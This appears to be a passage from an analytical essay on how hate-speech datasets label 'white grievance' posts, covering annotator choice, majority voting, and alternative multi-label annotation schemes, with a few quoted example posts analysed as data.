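The history of hate movements is a good reason to study majority victim claims as a separate type of hate, but not to use them as a test for hate, because sincere complainants make some of the same claims. Leaving minorities out of the category is also a less serious problem if annotators can still mark their posts as hateful under another heading. For example, annotators could label the Black writer's accusation against white people as a stereotype.

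### How annotators and instructions shape the label

Wang and colleagues would expect any label to be open to this kind of dispute. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's notion of an "ideal type", a simplified model that emphasises what the observer considers important and plays down the rest. The *Latent Hatred* category emphasises the rhetoric of white American nationalists, while the EXIST definition of sexism emphasises men who claim to be oppressed. A label for all groups would also involve a value judgement, that the same accusation deserves the same treatment whoever makes it.

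Following earlier work by Röttger and colleagues, their survey distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which ask annotators to apply the researchers' definition, from descriptive guidelines, which invite them to use their own judgement. Small, trained teams suit the prescriptive approach because discussion can bring everyone to the same interpretation. The three research assistants who sorted *Latent Hatred* worked this way. Their moderate agreement on white grievance therefore shows how consistently they applied the category, not whether the category correctly separates hostile grievance from sincere complaints.

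Changing the labeling rule can reverse a post's label even when annotators make no mistakes. The post "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" could well count as harmless under Parent and colleagues' exemption for criticism of double standards. Prescriptive rules also change over time. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have both revised their policies on transphobic hate speech.

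The choice of annotators matters more when the instructions leave room for judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that when a speaker's beliefs motivate a hateful post, an observer's judgement of it depends heavily on whether the observer shares those beliefs. Annotators' political leanings are therefore probably one of the most useful things to know about a dataset of grievance posts, yet only three of the 135 datasets include them, and 78 give no information about their annotators.

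A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 70% of people in one group would call a particular post hateful, against 30% in another group. If three annotators vote independently, the majority verdict depends on who they are:

| Annotators | Chance that the majority votes for hate |
|---|---|
| Three from the first group | 78% |
| Two from the first, one from the second | 62% |
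| One from the first, two from the second | 38% |
| Three from the second group | 22% |

For two annotators from the first group and one from the second, the figure is the chance that both members of the first group vote for hate, plus the chance that exactly one does and the third annotator agrees:

0.7 × 0.7 + (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.616

Whichever annotators were on the panel, the dataset would contain a single label, which a classifier would learn as the correct answer. At least 48 of the surveyed datasets use a simple majority vote. Another nine discard posts that annotators disagreed on. For grievance, this could remove many of the posts that would be most useful for training a detector.

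*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) examines real differences of this kind, using data from 16,221 US respondents to compare how much moderation people want across gender, racial and sexual-orientation groups. It argues that gaps in who judges content leave some groups less protected from content they consider toxic. Its respondents were not professional moderators applying a platform's rules, so their answers are closer to descriptive labelling by a crowd than to the work of a trained team.

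Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers document their assumptions and value judgements instead of searching for a complete definition. Such documentation would help users decide whether a dataset suits their purpose, but it would not resolve the dispute over majorities. The survey did not test whether better documentation leads to better detectors.

### A label for any group

The simplest alternative is a label for any post that presents the writer's group as wronged and disparages another group as the culprit. It would cover white grievance as well as posts by men who blame women, Hindus who blame Muslims and Black separatists who blame white people. It would apply to both sentences in the right-hand column and to neither Norvale sentence.

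This label would also remove the need to decide who counts as a majority. Hindus are a majority in India but a minority in Britain. White people are a small minority in South Africa, yet one of Im's prompts included a *Latent Hatred* grievance post about white South Africans. That post clearly fits the category's name, but it fits the category's reference to "majority groups" only if the annotator thinks of white people as a majority somewhere else.

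The main risk is that people and software apply an even-handed definition unevenly. The Annenberg School for Communication describes Fasching and Lelkes's study of seven systems, including OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems often classified identical hateful content differently and were especially inconsistent across demographic groups. These models are no longer current, but Wang and Song found that newer ones also miss more hate against some groups than others.

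A broad label could also harm people who report racism, because annotators might count "my group was wronged" as meeting half of the label's criteria. The annotation instructions would have to exclude complaints about a particular person, company or decision, and give examples from both majority and minority groups.

### Separate labels for blame, scope and action

Another option is to replace the single verdict on each post with three labels: who the writer blames, how far the blame extends and what action the writer urges. The table applies these labels to two of the invented sentences and two posts from *Latent Hatred*.

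| Post | Who is blamed | How far the blame extends | Action urged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Norvale Foods refused to promote me because I am white." | A company | One decision | None |
| "Black people keep us white people out of good jobs." | Black people | The whole group | None |
| "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | Activists, perhaps Black people | A movement, perhaps a race | None |
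| "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | Nobody explicitly | – | Exclusion by race |

Wang and colleagues call this a "parallel" structure and found it in only seven of the 135 datasets. Their example is a 2019 dataset by Ousidhoum and colleagues, which has independent sets of labels for directness, type of hostility, target, group and sentiment. Hierarchical schemes appear in 54 datasets, 43 of which begin with a yes-or-no question such as whether a post is hateful.

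*Latent Hatred* also labels grievance only in posts already judged hateful, so its harmless complaints have no grievance label. If annotators recorded who is blamed in harmless posts as well as hateful ones, researchers could find harmless complaints about the treatment of white people and calculate how often a detector wrongly flags them.

Some of the labels may also be easier to predict than whether a text is hateful. The ADL recommends looking for plural nouns as a marker of white supremacist speech, and a plural such as "whites" or "Jews" can signal a claim about a whole group. This is only a surface cue, because people who report or condemn generalisations use the same plurals.

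Someone would still have to decide which labels should get a post flagged. A platform might flag any post that blames a whole race or urges its exclusion, which would catch both sentences in the right-hand column but not the Norvale sentences. A platform that wanted to treat majorities differently could also label which group is complaining and include that in its rule. The rule would still reflect a political choice, but users could see that choice and the platform could change it without relabelling the data.

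The extra labels would cost more and give annotators more chances to disagree. If two annotators agreed on each of the three labels 80% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three for only 51% of posts (0.8³). Annotators would also still have to interpret indirect accusations. For the Black Lives Matter post, they would have to decide whether its writer blames a movement or Black people, but the dataset would at least record that this was where they disagreed.
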